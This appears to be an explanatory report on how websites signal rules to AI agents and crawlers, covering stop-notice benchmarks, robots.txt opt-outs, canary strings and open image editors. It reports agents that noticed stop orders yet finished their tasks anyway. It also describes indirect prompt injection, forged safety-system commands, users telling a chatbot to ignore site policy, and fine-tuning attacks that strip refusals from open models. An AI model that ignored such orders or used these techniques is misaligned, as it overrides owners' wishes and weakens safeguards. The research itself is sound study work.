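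Many agents don't look for a site's rules at all. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested six agents on 1,626 popular websites whose terms of service or robots.txt files prohibit scraping, the automated copying of a site's content. When simply asked to scrape the home page, five of the six agents almost always did so. When the request also included the text of the site's rules, Claude Opus 4.6 refrained from scraping 84% of the sites, Gemini 3.1 Pro 75% and GPT-5.2 74%, but Qwen3 Max only 3%. Qwen clearly had the rules and didn't follow them. For Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, much of the problem seems to have been that they hadn't seen the rules, although a model may also give more weight to text in the user's own request than to text it finds on a page.

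Agents can also notice an order to stop and ignore it. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini run a routine server check and, partway through, told them to stop. When the order was at the end of a command's output, the agents mentioned it in none of 20 trials. When it was a message in the conversation, they mentioned it in all 20 but still finished the job every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the order was in the output.

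### Four texts and 550 harmful tasks

KILLBENCH, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026, measures only compliance. They put the text on the second page each agent opened, so every agent that hadn't already refused its task received it. On a real website some agents would miss the text, so the results are best read as upper limits.

The benchmark has 250 harmless tasks and 550 harmful ones in eight categories, including harassment, misinformation, collecting personal details and scanning a website for weaknesses. The harmful requests use wording meant to get past a model's safety training, because a refusal at the start wouldn't show whether the notice works. The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, the open-weight models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, and a version of Qwen3.5 with its safety training removed. Some agents could also process images.

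The main score leaves out agents that refused before they saw the text:

$$\text{halt rate} = \frac{h}{1-r}$$

Here $h$ is the share of all tasks in which the agent stopped as soon as it met the text, before doing anything harmful, and $r$ is the share it refused at the start. For example, a text-only GPT-5.2 agent refused 26.7% of the tasks at the start and stopped at the legal notice in another 53.8%, so its halt rate was 53.8 / (100 − 26.7), or about 73%.

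| Text on the page | Mean halt rate |
|---|---|
| Learned text | 47.1% |
| Hand-written command | 46.3% |
| Plain legal notice | 22.6% |
| Machine-optimised characters | 3.7% |

One language model wrote candidates for the learned text, agents tried to work on pages that contained them, and another model scored the results. An algorithm gave more trials to candidates that were doing well and chose the best of the 100. This training used different models from the final test. The learned text's lead over the hand-written command is too small to mean much, since the team ran each combination of text and agent only once.

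The machine-optimised characters look like gibberish. A program searched for a sequence that would make one small Llama model refuse. Even on that model, in the setting used for the search, the sequence stopped only about 14% of tasks, and it had little effect on other models. Similarly, perturbations computed against one image editor often fail on another.

The highest halt rate was 98.1%, for the learned text on a Grok-4.3 agent that could process images. The same text halted the equivalent Gemma 4 agent 26% of the time. Averaged over all four texts, the halt rate was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma 4. This variation is a serious weakness, because the university can't choose which model the harasser uses. An operator can also prepare an agent to ignore such texts, and the averages include some agents prepared that way.

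### How honest the legal notice is

The hand-written command is a forged message from the safety system of the agent's own platform. The legal notice is the closest of the four to an honest public marker. It limits the site to human users and cites real American, British and European laws, in plain prose that human visitors can also read.

The notice stopped the text-only GPT-5.2 agent 73% of the time and the Qwen model without safety training 0.2% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the notice works where training has taught a model to respect the law. The Qwen model offers some support for this, because it stopped for the command 36% of the time, so it was reading the page and could be stopped. But Gemma 4 still had its safety training, and its text-only agent stopped for the notice only 3% of the time. The results for agents that could process images are even harder to explain.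 The notice's halt rate fell to 37% on GPT-5.2 but rose from 28% to 64% on Grok-4.3.

Besides stating the law, the notice has a paragraph telling AI models to stop at once, decline the task and return control to their operator. That order may matter more than the statutes. When Zhong and colleagues used a general privacy notice, most of the chatbots they tested ignored it every time, but when the notice gave explicit instructions on how to answer, the same chatbots refused in 70–100% of attempts. Those were older models answering questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

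A cautious site owner might not want to publish this notice unchanged. It presents continued automated access as a violation of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), a 2022 ruling in a case involving LinkedIn clarified that access without logging in could not count as "without authorization" under that law. The ruling also supported a platform's right to ban automated access in its terms of service. The notice also warns that the site records automated visits and reports violations to the police, which would be false on most websites. A more accurate version might work just as well, but KILLBENCH doesn't include one.

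Munirathinam tested a short notice without legal threats, though on servers instead of web pages. It told agents that this was a production system (one in live use), that automated access was prohibited, and that they should disconnect. The agents' task was to check free disk space. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each withdrew in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. An honest notice can therefore work quite well on an agent that has just connected and has a harmless task.

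### Harmless agents stop too

Stopping harmless agents is the main objection to these texts. Lee and colleagues put the same four on the pages used for the 250 harmless tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the model:

| Text on the page | Harmful tasks stopped | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Hand-written command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Learned text | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Plain legal notice | 31.9% | 1.6% |
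| Machine-optimised characters | 6.1% | 48.4% |

The middle column averages results from three versions of the GPT-5.2 agent and includes all harmful tasks, even those the agent refused before it saw the text. That is why the legal notice's figure is lower here than the 73% above.

Even on the more favourable measure, the legal notice stopped only 73% of the text-only agents that hadn't already refused a harmful task, while it eliminated 98% of the successes on harmless tasks. The difference may arise because the harmful requests were worded to overcome a model's reluctance. A site that used the notice could block nearly all harmless agents while about a quarter of the harmful ones continued.

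The harmless agents correctly followed the notice, which banned all automated access. A blind student might use an agent to find a tutor's office hours in the same staff directory that the harasser wants to copy. Both agents would read the same page, which contains no information about why either of them is there.

Lee and colleagues suggest writing notices that tell an agent to stop only if its task is unauthorised. For instance, the university could tell agents not to compile lists of contact details. This would spare the student, but it would also block a conference organiser who wants to invite the whole department. If the notice banned only lists meant for harassment, the harasser could claim to be organising a conference. In one of the benchmark's harmful requests, the user similarly asks for every name, email address and phone number on a site on behalf of a wedding planner. The agent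 has to judge the purpose from what the user typed, and the notice can't help it detect a lie.

The learned text let 22% of the harmless tasks through. Lee and colleagues think this is partly because the text leads a model to conclude that its task is illegitimate, rather than just ordering it to stop. But the text also includes an instruction to refuse every request, whatever its topic or apparent purpose, so the agents that completed harmless tasks may just have disobeyed that instruction.

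A site owner could limit the damage by putting the notice only on pages where misuse would be serious, such as payment forms or bulk downloads. Both the student and the harasser could then use agents to read the staff directory, and a customer could not have an agent pay a bill.

Permission from the owner is also hard to handle. Munirathinam told the agents that the server's owner had authorised the disk check, a claim neither model could verify. GPT-4o then ignored the notice in four of five trials, while GPT-4o mini still withdrew in all five. Photoshop's banknote detector likewise could not verify that the designer had written permission from the Bank of England.

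### Refusing, masking and redirecting

A notice can restrict an agent without stopping it completely. Zhong and colleagues tried notices meant to make a chatbot refuse to say anything about a page, reveal only the parts the owner allowed (masking), or send the user to another address (redirection).

They looked for text that would hold up against a persistent user. If $z$ is the text added to the page, $q$ is the user's question and $r$ is the chatbot's answer, the problem is roughly

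$$\min_{z}\;\max_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[J(r)\big]$$

where $J$ measures how far the answer departs from what the owner wanted. The inner step finds the question that does most to defeat the text, and the outer step finds the text that best withstands it. Nobody outside the companies can calculate this exactly, so the team approximated it by trying out questions, reading the answers and having Claude Sonnet 4 revise the text.

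Most of the pages belonged to invented people, and some were real home pages whose owners had agreed to take part. When the page contained explicit instructions, masking succeeded in 81–100% of attempts on the chatbots the researchers could test. Redirection was almost as reliable, except with GPT-4o mini, where it worked only 54% of the time on one of the two hosting services.

Users could often persuade a chatbot to drop its refusal. On that service, when the user replied to a refusal by telling GPT-4o to ignore the site's policy, it kept refusing 35% of the time. After the team repeated the key statements and added stricter wording, it kept refusing 90% of the time.

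Masking seems the most useful of the three for the staff directory. A chatbot could give the student the tutor's office hours and leave out everyone's phone numbers. But the university would still have to decide what to hide from every visitor, and a student who urgently needed to call the tutor would be refused the number just as the harasser would.

### Developers treat such text as an attack

Security researchers call instructions hidden in a web page or document "indirect prompt injection." *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes it as an evolving threat that lets an attacker influence a model through the data it reads. A page that can make an agent abandon its task might also make it send somebody's files to a stranger. Developers therefore have a strong reason to train models to ignore instructions in web pages. The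 better they succeed, the less the hand-written command and the learned text should work.

Google found that some websites already use embedded instructions to deter AI agents. A larger survey, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026), found about 15,400 embedded instructions in a search of 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect data. About 70% of all the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display.

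These instructions rarely worked. Across 13 models, compliance never exceeded 8%, and it was about 1% or less when the model received the page with its structure intact instead of as plain text. KILLBENCH's much higher rates are probably partly due to its longer and more carefully designed texts, whereas many of the instructions on real websites are a single crude line telling the model to forget its orders and produce random numbers.

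As with Anthropic's test string, a developer who wanted to honour owners' wishes would need a way to tell a genuine notice from an attack.

### A channel that agents would have to honour

Lee and colleagues regard text on web pages as a stopgap. They would prefer an authenticated channel for sites to state rules that software can read and agents must honour. Several groups are working on parts of this. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark for online shops, lists proposals for signed requests, permission manifests, and machine-readable terms with signed receipts.

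The work on signed requests is furthest along. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on identifying automated visitors. The group's September 2026 draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), describes how an agent would sign each request with a secret key. The website would fetch the matching public key from an address named in the request and check the signature. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which provides security services to websites, and Major works at Google, which builds agents, so the effort has support from both kinds of company.

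A valid signature authenticates the agent to the website, but it doesn't convey the site's rules to the agent or show that the agent is benign or its request authorised. The charter in IETF's *Web Bot Auth* explicitly excludes a vocabulary for the intentions of automated visitors, which a site would need to tell a student from a harasser. The charter called for the technical standard to be submitted for approval in April 2026, but the standard was still a working draft in September.

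*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each site publish a file called agent-permissions.json, whose rules can cover individual actions. For example, a site could let an agent read a page but require it to ask a human before following links, or limit it to ten posts an hour. Such rules are much more precise than an order to stop, though they still depend on what the agent does and not why. The file normally sits at a fixed address on the site, so a commenter couldn't easily plant one the way a Wikipedia editor planted Claude's test string on a talk page.

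Compliance is voluntary, and Marro and colleagues advise that agent programs treat the file as untrusted, because a hostile site could hide an attack in its written guidelines. But they have also released software that can enforce the simpler rules without relying on the model's judgement. It checks the file before the browser carries out a click and blocks the click if the site forbids it. The refusal would then be built into the program around the model. Munirathinam tested a similar idea with a program that looked for a standard halt message and ended the agent's run when it found one. It worked in all 120 trials across six models, compared with 23% when the models were left to stop by themselves. But the agent's operator has to install such a program, and an operator who is using the agent to harass someone has no reason to do so.

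No developer or standards body is publicly known to be building the whole channel, with rules that agents must follow. Websites might be able to impose such rules by contract, as American broadcasters do with encrypted television. A site could admit only agents that sign their requests and whose developers have promised to obey its manifest. The harasser would then look for an unsigned agent that passes for an ordinary person's browser, and the IETF group's charter doesn't cover detecting such agents.

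## Opt-out signals for AI web crawlers

Several of the largest AI developers have publicly agreed to obey the rules in websites' robots.txt files. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also backed a single robots.txt entry that would opt a site out of AI training at all four companies. This is the best record so far of developers agreeing to read a protective marker. The agreement covers how companies collect web pages and doesn't affect what a model does with a photograph that somebody uploads. No developer is known to have promised that its agents will obey notices written into web pages.

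### How robots.txt works

Suppose a wedding photographer wants to keep Anthropic's training crawler, ClaudeBot, out of her galleries but doesn't mind it reading her press kit. She puts a text file called robots.txt at the top level of her website, with three lines:

```
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Before ClaudeBot collects a page, it downloads this file, looks for rules under its own name, and compares the page's address with each one. The single slash matches every page on the site, and the third line matches only pages in the press-kit folder. When both match, the longer rule applies, so ClaudeBot may collect the logo in the press kit but should leave the wedding pictures alone.

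The server does not enforce these opt-out signals. A crawler that skipped the file containing them would receive a site's wedding pictures like any other visitor. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft standard for such signals, states that preferences "are not a security mechanism".

The rules in robots.txt also apply only to addresses on one site, not to the pictures themselves. If the bride posts the same photograph on her own blog, the photographer's robots.txt has no effect there, and a copy saved to someone's computer carries no rules. The woman who posts her picture on a social network is worse off, because the network controls the robots.txt file.

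Timing is another problem, described as "crawl time vs. inference time" in a document from the RFC Editor, which publishes internet standards. A crawler reads the owner's preference when it collects a page, but the company may use the data much later and for several purposes. The owner may also opt out after the crawler has collected the page. Anthropic treats a block on ClaudeBot as a request to leave the site's future material out of training, but doesn't promise to remove what it has already collected.

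Most site owners haven't written rules for named AI crawlers. According to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, about 13% of 668,523 websites sampled in September 2026 had such rules, which can grant permission as well as refuse it.

### Pages that a user asks for

Anthropic runs three bots and says they all honour robots.txt. ClaudeBot collects possible training data, Claude-SearchBot improves search results, and Claude-User fetches pages when somebody asks Claude a question. Anthropic also promises not to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. It advises site owners against simply blocking its bots' internet addresses, because a blocked bot can't read robots.txt.

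OpenAI and Google make similar promises about automatic crawling, but not about pages that a user requests:

| Company | Collecting training data | Search | Pages a user asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| OpenAI | Obeys | Obeys | Rules "may not apply" |
| Google | Obeys | Obeys | Generally ignores the rules |

PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reported that OpenAI's robots.txt instructions used to cover the bot that fetches pages for ChatGPT users, but that the company later removed it from the list. OpenAI's stated reason for treating this bot differently is that a user starts the fetch.

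Google gives the same reason for a family of tools that includes NotebookLM, which reads sources that users choose, and Google-Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for people. Google introduced Google-Agent in March 2026, according to its *Changelog*. In November the company published a guide for site owners who want to make sure the agent can access their sites.

There is a decent argument for this exception. An agent that looks up a page for a blind student does what other students do with a browser, and browsers don't check robots.txt. But the exception also suggests that refusals in image editors are less likely, because the stranger with the wedding photograph is also a user who started the action. If OpenAI and Google let a user's request override the owner's preference when their own software fetches the page, they have even less reason to reject a file that the user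 supplies.

Anthropic's policy shows that a developer can choose differently, though its customers then can't ask Claude about a page that blocks Claude-User. The policy's promise doesn't automatically extend to the browsers Anthropic hosts for Claude's longer tasks, which the company describes separately from the three bots. Claude's web search also relies on outside search partners. To keep a page out of those results, Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* recommends either a different marker (a "noindex" tag in the page's code) or a password.

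### One entry for four companies

Publishers have long complained that they have to name each company's crawler separately and keep the list up to date. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposed a simple remedy in October 2026. Kevin Kelley works on standards at Anthropic, and his idea was to replace the crawler's name with a purpose. The photographer would change the first of her three lines to:

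```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
```

The other two lines stay as they are. Every participating company would then read the group as refusing AI training on everything outside the press kit. The format needs no new syntax, so programs that already read robots.txt need little change.

Anthropic says it began recognising the entry on 30 October and is extending support across its services. OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. Microsoft will begin on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026).

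Companies also interpret the same opt-out line differently. Google will treat it as a block on Google-Extended, its existing opt-out (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). Google-Extended covers both training and "grounding" in the Gemini app, which means looking up web pages to support an answer. A photographer who objects only to training would therefore also keep her pages out of those answers. Anthropic gives a rule that names ClaudeBot priority over the shared entry. If she had a forgotten rule admitting ClaudeBot, Anthropic would keep training on her pictures after she added the new refusal.

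A general rule for all bots doesn't count as the shared refusal. Sasson notes that such a rule can never match the new entry, so a site that disallowed all crawlers years ago still hasn't stated a training preference in this format.

Critics quoted in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) raise more basic objections. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, reads the draft as permitting training unless the owner opts out. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents website owners, called the entry "window dressing" because the companies haven't promised to stop buying data from other scrapers or using public collections such as Common Crawl. Bannister's objection seems stronger, because a company could keep its own crawler out of the photographer's galleries and still train on copies of her pictures made by someone else.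 Meta has not committed to the entry.

The agreement was probably a small concession for the companies, which all had opt-outs already. Losing one photographer's galleries hardly affects a model trained on much of the web, and customers see no error message when a crawler skips them. A refusal in an image editor would interrupt a paying customer's task, so the agreement is weak evidence that the same companies would build in such refusals.

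### The unfinished standard

Kelley's draft has no official standing. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, reports that it receives more than 1,000 a year. She adds that the lack of official standing may not matter if the four companies use Kelley's draft anyway.

The IETF set up a working group on AI preferences in early 2025. The group has adopted two other drafts, one defining the uses that an owner can allow or refuse and the other describing how to attach those preferences to content. Cooper reports that the group has nearly settled what "AI training" and "search" mean, after a heated argument about search. It is still arguing about what happens after training, when a finished model reads a page to answer a question. She thinks the industry's attention has moved to this use, which the shared entry doesn't cover.

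Keller and Thomson edit the draft that defines the uses. Their September 2026 version, which carries a warning that none of it yet reflects consensus, has three categories:

| Category | What the owner can allow or refuse |
|---|---|
| AI training | Changing the learned parameters of a generative model |
| AI use | Giving the content to a generative model, unless the user provides it directly |
| Search | Selecting content and sending people to where it is |

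The exception in the second row excludes the wedding photograph because the stranger provides it directly. Even a developer that followed the finished standard perfectly could edit the picture. The group hasn't decided whether giving a model a web address counts as providing the content directly. If it does, the category would exclude many of the requests that OpenAI and Google already exempt.

The first row has a gap as well. It leaves out models that only classify or rank things, so a company could train a face recognition system on the photograph without going against the owner's stated preference.

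When several people state preferences about the same file, the draft lets any refusal prevail by default. This protects an owner whose picture appears in several places, but it also lets one forged refusal override a genuine permission. Keller and Thomson acknowledge that a recipient often can't tell who stated a preference. A robots.txt file shows only which server it came from.

### European law

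These signals have more legal force in the EU than elsewhere. A 2019 EU copyright directive lets companies with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the owner has reserved that right. Owners can reserve it by machine-readable means for works on the public internet. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

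A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show compliance. Under its copyright chapter, signatories commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt and to honouring other suitable machine-readable signals, including file metadata. In principle, this commitment could cover a flag in a photograph's metadata, at least during crawling.

The signatories, which Cooper describes as most of the largest American and European model companies, include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made no commitment under the copyright chapter. The AI Act still applies to both companies, because its rules cover developers whether or not they sign. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce those rules on these models.

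In November 2026 the code was still voluntary, and the standard it was supposed to draw on was unfinished. Cooper writes that work on the code was part of the reason the IETF began work on the standard. The law therefore required developers to respect machine-readable refusals before anyone had agreed on a full set of them.

Britain has used competition law instead. In June 2026 its competition regulator, the CMA, required Google to give publishers more control over AI features in search. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reported that Google was then launching a test version of an opt-out switch. Google says the switch keeps a site's content out of certain AI answers in search but doesn't affect training, so a publisher who wants to refuse both needs two separate controls.

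### Measuring whether crawlers comply

The most striking recent figure doesn't measure compliance at all. ScalePost, a company that tracks AI traffic for publishers, counted about a billion requests in 30 days from crawlers run by the four companies. Abu-Fadel reports that only 0.15% of them were for robots.txt. That sounds as if the crawlers hardly ever looked, but a crawler can read the file once and then fetch thousands of pages. ScalePost's sample covered a little over 50 publisher properties, so the average works out at

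$$\frac{0.0015 \times 10^9}{50 \times 30 \times 4} = 250$$

robots.txt requests per company, per property, per day. A property may include many separate sites, each with its own file, and the average could hide a crawler that never checks. Still, the figure is perfectly compatible with crawlers that check often.

TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. Search Engine Journal explains that TollBit counts any request for a forbidden address as a bypass, regardless of what the bot's operator has promised. A page fetched for a ChatGPT user can therefore count as a violation even though OpenAI says the rules may not apply to it. Part of the increase may come from people asking chatbots to read more pages. TollBit also benefits if publishers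 conclude that robots.txt doesn't work.

Kim and colleagues, university researchers with less at stake commercially, tested compliance in a 2025 study, *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*. They changed the robots.txt rules on their own institution's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots were less likely to comply when the rules were stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. One institution's websites may not be typical, but changing the rules and watching the response is a much better method than counting requests for the file.

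The best-known dispute is between Cloudflare, which sells bot-blocking services, and the AI search company Perplexity. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that it had set up new websites that no search engine listed, with robots.txt files that disallowed all bots. It said Perplexity still gave detailed information from these sites when asked about them. Cloudflare also accused Perplexity of switching to a crawler disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser when sites blocked its declared crawlers. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that fetching a page to answer someone's question isn't crawling.

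The second half of that reply may explain what happened on the test sites. According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity says its bot for user requests generally ignores robots.txt. That policy doesn't excuse disguising the bot, which would also get around site owners who had tried to block the company outright. Perplexity denied using a disguise, and outsiders can't easily determine whose traffic it was. Cloudflare reported that ChatGPT, given the same test, read the robots.txt file and stopped.

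### Canary strings

AI researchers add a canary string to each test file to keep the questions out of training data, because a model's score means little if it has already seen the answers. The string is usually a long random code with a sentence asking developers not to train on the material. Developers can search their data for the code and discard every document that contains it. Unlike a robots.txt rule, the string stays with the file when somebody copies it whole. Unlike the test string that made Claude stop, it is meant for filtering data before training, so it doesn't stop a finished model from reading the file.

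Outsiders can also use the random code to check whether a model has been exposed to marked text, because the code is too long to guess. The best-known string comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests assembled by hundreds of researchers. OpenAI admitted in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data, and it left the test out of its results. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could recite the BIG-bench string.

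Developers are meant to discard every document containing the string. A model's reciting it suggests that the developer failed to do so, but doesn't prove that the model saw the test questions, since people also quote the string in online discussions. Failure to recite the string is weak evidence that a model didn't train on the questions, because the model may not have memorised the string, or someone may have posted the questions without it.

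At least one developer, Anthropic, said in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it discarded any training document in which it found a known canary string. Developers have an unusually good reason to do this, because they need trustworthy tests of their own models and lose very little data. If some strings still end up in training data even so, a photographer's opt-out is likely to work less well, and she has no random code she could use to check whether it was ignored.

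## Open-weight models without the refusal

A company can keep its own crawler out of a photographer's galleries indefinitely, but it loses that kind of control over an image editor once it publishes the weights. People can then remove a separate marker detector, as GNU Radio's users could have deleted a flag detector, or try to train away a refusal built into the model.

A trained-in refusal might also weaken by accident, because people retrain open models for ordinary reasons, such as teaching them a drawing style. Earlier releases without the refusal stay in circulation too. Their pictures will eventually look dated, but someone who wants to humiliate a colleague may not care.

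### Stable Diffusion's filter and watermark

Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022. After the model made a picture, the accompanying software ran a filter to detect sexually explicit content and added an invisible watermark so that people could later recognise the picture as machine-made. Neither safeguard checked for protective markers, but the release shows what can happen to safeguards that run separately from a model.

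Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the filter as included by default, with parameters that "can be readily adjusted". Users could switch off both steps, or load the weights into another program that had neither. The company presented the filter as a way to remove pictures that users might not want. People who don't want to see nudity by accident have a reason to leave it on, but no user has a similar reason to keep a detector that blocks their own requests.

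Another company, Runway ML, released version 1.5 that October. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), by the child safety nonprofit Thorn, reports that offenders in dark web communities mostly made AI child abuse imagery with models that hobbyists had made by training this version further on adult pornography. A working filter for explicit content should have blocked those pictures, so the offenders had presumably removed or bypassed it. Thorn thought that more care by the original developers would have had limited effect unless the hobbyists had been equally careful.

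In 2024, nearly two years after its release, version 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face indicated that it hadn't taken the model down, and Thorn thought Runway probably had. Other sites continued to offer it.

The filter is still available, but few people use it. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, had a language model read the source code of popular Hugging Face "Spaces", which let anyone try an AI model in a web browser. Only 3% of those that produced images or video had code to check the results, typically Stable Diffusion's old filter. None checked what users typed or uploaded. The central banks' banknote detector was also free, and Adobe installed it, but Adobe had a reputation to protect and the central banks had asked for its help. Hobbyists who put an open model online might well ignore a free detector for photographs.

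### Training meant to survive more training

Researchers have tried to make trained-in safeguards harder to remove, mostly in language models, with discouraging results so far. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes leading defences of this kind as brittle even against simple attacks. The defences have also been hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix that with a common set of nine attacks, tested on 21 open-weight models.

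*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead removes dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has no hidden knowledge for a little fine-tuning to bring back. The resulting models withstood a larger amount of hostile fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even thousands of steps of further training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It also found that most developers of leading open-weight models publish no hostile fine-tuning tests. The only exception it identified was OpenAI's gpt-oss.

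Filtering the training data could make an image editor bad at drawing naked people, but it can't make the editor refuse the wedding photograph, because the editor must still be able to put people into new clothes and places for other users. A refusal triggered by a marker blocks something the model can still do, so it is more like the brittle safeguards than like data filtering, which is durable. GuardDoor looks especially easy to undo, because it retrains only the encoder and the original encoder is still in circulation.

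### The open editors of late 2026

How much this matters depends partly on how good the open editors are. Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* ranks editors by blind votes, in which people choose the better of two edits of the same picture. These are some of its scores from late September 2026. The three open-weight editors are those that Artificial Analysis listed as the best open-weight ones in the spring.

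| Editor | Weights | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (OpenAI) | Closed | September 2026 | 1181 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Google) | Closed | November 2025 | 1099 |
| Grok Imagine, January version (xAI) | Closed | January 2026 | 1069 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct (Tencent) | Open | January 2026 | 1065 |
| Qwen Image Edit Plus 2511 (Alibaba) | Open | November 2025 | 1022 |
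| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B (Black Forest Labs) | Open | January 2026 | 1015 |

These are Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess. On the usual scale, a lead of $D$ points means that voters should prefer the higher-ranked editor with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

OpenAI's editor leads Tencent's open editor by 116 points, which gives $P \approx 0.66$, so voters would choose Tencent's picture about one time in three. The gap was similar in a separate ranking by Arena (2026), where a Tencent model with a community licence was 91 points behind the leader in March.

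How many months the open editors lag depends on when you measure. In January, Tencent's editor beat every model on the list released before November 2025, so it was only about two months behind. By late September, none of the three open editors had caught up with Google's model from the previous November, a lag of at least ten months. Alibaba's newer Qwen-Image-2.1 hadn't caught up either, with a score of 1074, and it is unclear whether that model is open-weight.

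The comparison with Grok probably matters more than the lag. Tencent's editor scores within the margin of error of the one xAI released in January, the month of the Grok scandal. Pictures of roughly that quality were good enough to humiliate people, so the lag probably protects few of them. People refused by a closed editor have a decent open substitute, as Photoshop users had in GIMP.

None of these open editors is publicly known to ship with a detector for protective markers.

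### Which tools people use for abuse

Most research on the misuse of image editors concerns sexual pictures, so it provides little evidence about fakes like the handcuffs picture. Whether a model is open or closed is a poor predictor of how much skill a person needs to make sexual pictures with it.

ISD, a research institute that studies online harms, identified 181 websites where people can upload a photograph and get back a sexualized version (*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem*, 2026). Together they had about 40 million unique visitors a month. ISD says such tools typically run on open models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. The site's operator handles the model, so the visitor needs only a photograph and sometimes as little as a dollar. Mantzarlis reported in December that at least two of ten leading sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen (*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers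 starts today*, 2026).

Other people modify the models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to depict particular people, and 96% of the variants targeted women. Most were on Civitai, another model-sharing site. This is a count of models, though, and the number of pictures each one produced may range from hardly any to thousands.

To find out what people ask image editors to do, Bouchaud and Semenzin put their own image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face. The Spaces looked like ordinary editors but only recorded each request and returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Most of the sexual requests were to undress or sexualize the person in the picture, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. The proportion of sexual requests may be so high partly because closed editors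 refuse them, so people take them to open ones.

For child abuse imagery, the evidence points more clearly to open models. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes the arrival of open-source diffusion models as a step change in misuse, including by people without technical expertise. Thorn's findings on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fit this, although they date from 2024.

A closed product such as Grok can also do enormous damage. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok produced about 270,000 sexualized pictures a day during the surge. ISD's ten busiest websites had 161 million visits from December to February, or about 1.8 million a day, so they would have matched that estimate if one visit in seven had produced a picture. Nobody has published the actual rate, and many of Grok's pictures showed people in bikinis, whereas the websites specialize in nudity. Still,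 the comparison suggests that both sources are too large to ignore.

### Whether refusals in closed editors would help

Some people would conclude that the scheme is pointless, because anyone whom a closed editor refuses can go elsewhere. Others think most casual misuse follows the easiest tool, so even a small obstacle prevents some of it. The disagreement is mostly about one number. For photographs that carry a marker, the share of misuse that the refusals prevent is roughly

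$$c \times r \times (1-m)$$

where $c$ is the share of misuse that would otherwise happen in products with the refusal, $r$ is the share of those attempts that the refusal stops, and $m$ is the share of stopped people who succeed with another tool. Suppose $c$ is 40% and $r$ is 90%. If half the stopped people succeed elsewhere, the scheme prevents 18% of the misuse. If nine in ten do, it prevents less than 4%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good figures for any of them.

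For sexual pictures, $m$ could be high. A quarter of the visits to the ten busiest sites ISD studied came from ordinary search results, so a person whom ChatGPT refuses may need only one search to find a site that will make the picture. Perturbations offer little help there, since Nasery and colleagues had to know which local model an attacker would use. A marker would also add little in the closed editors that already refuse these requests, as ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama did throughout Reuters' test.

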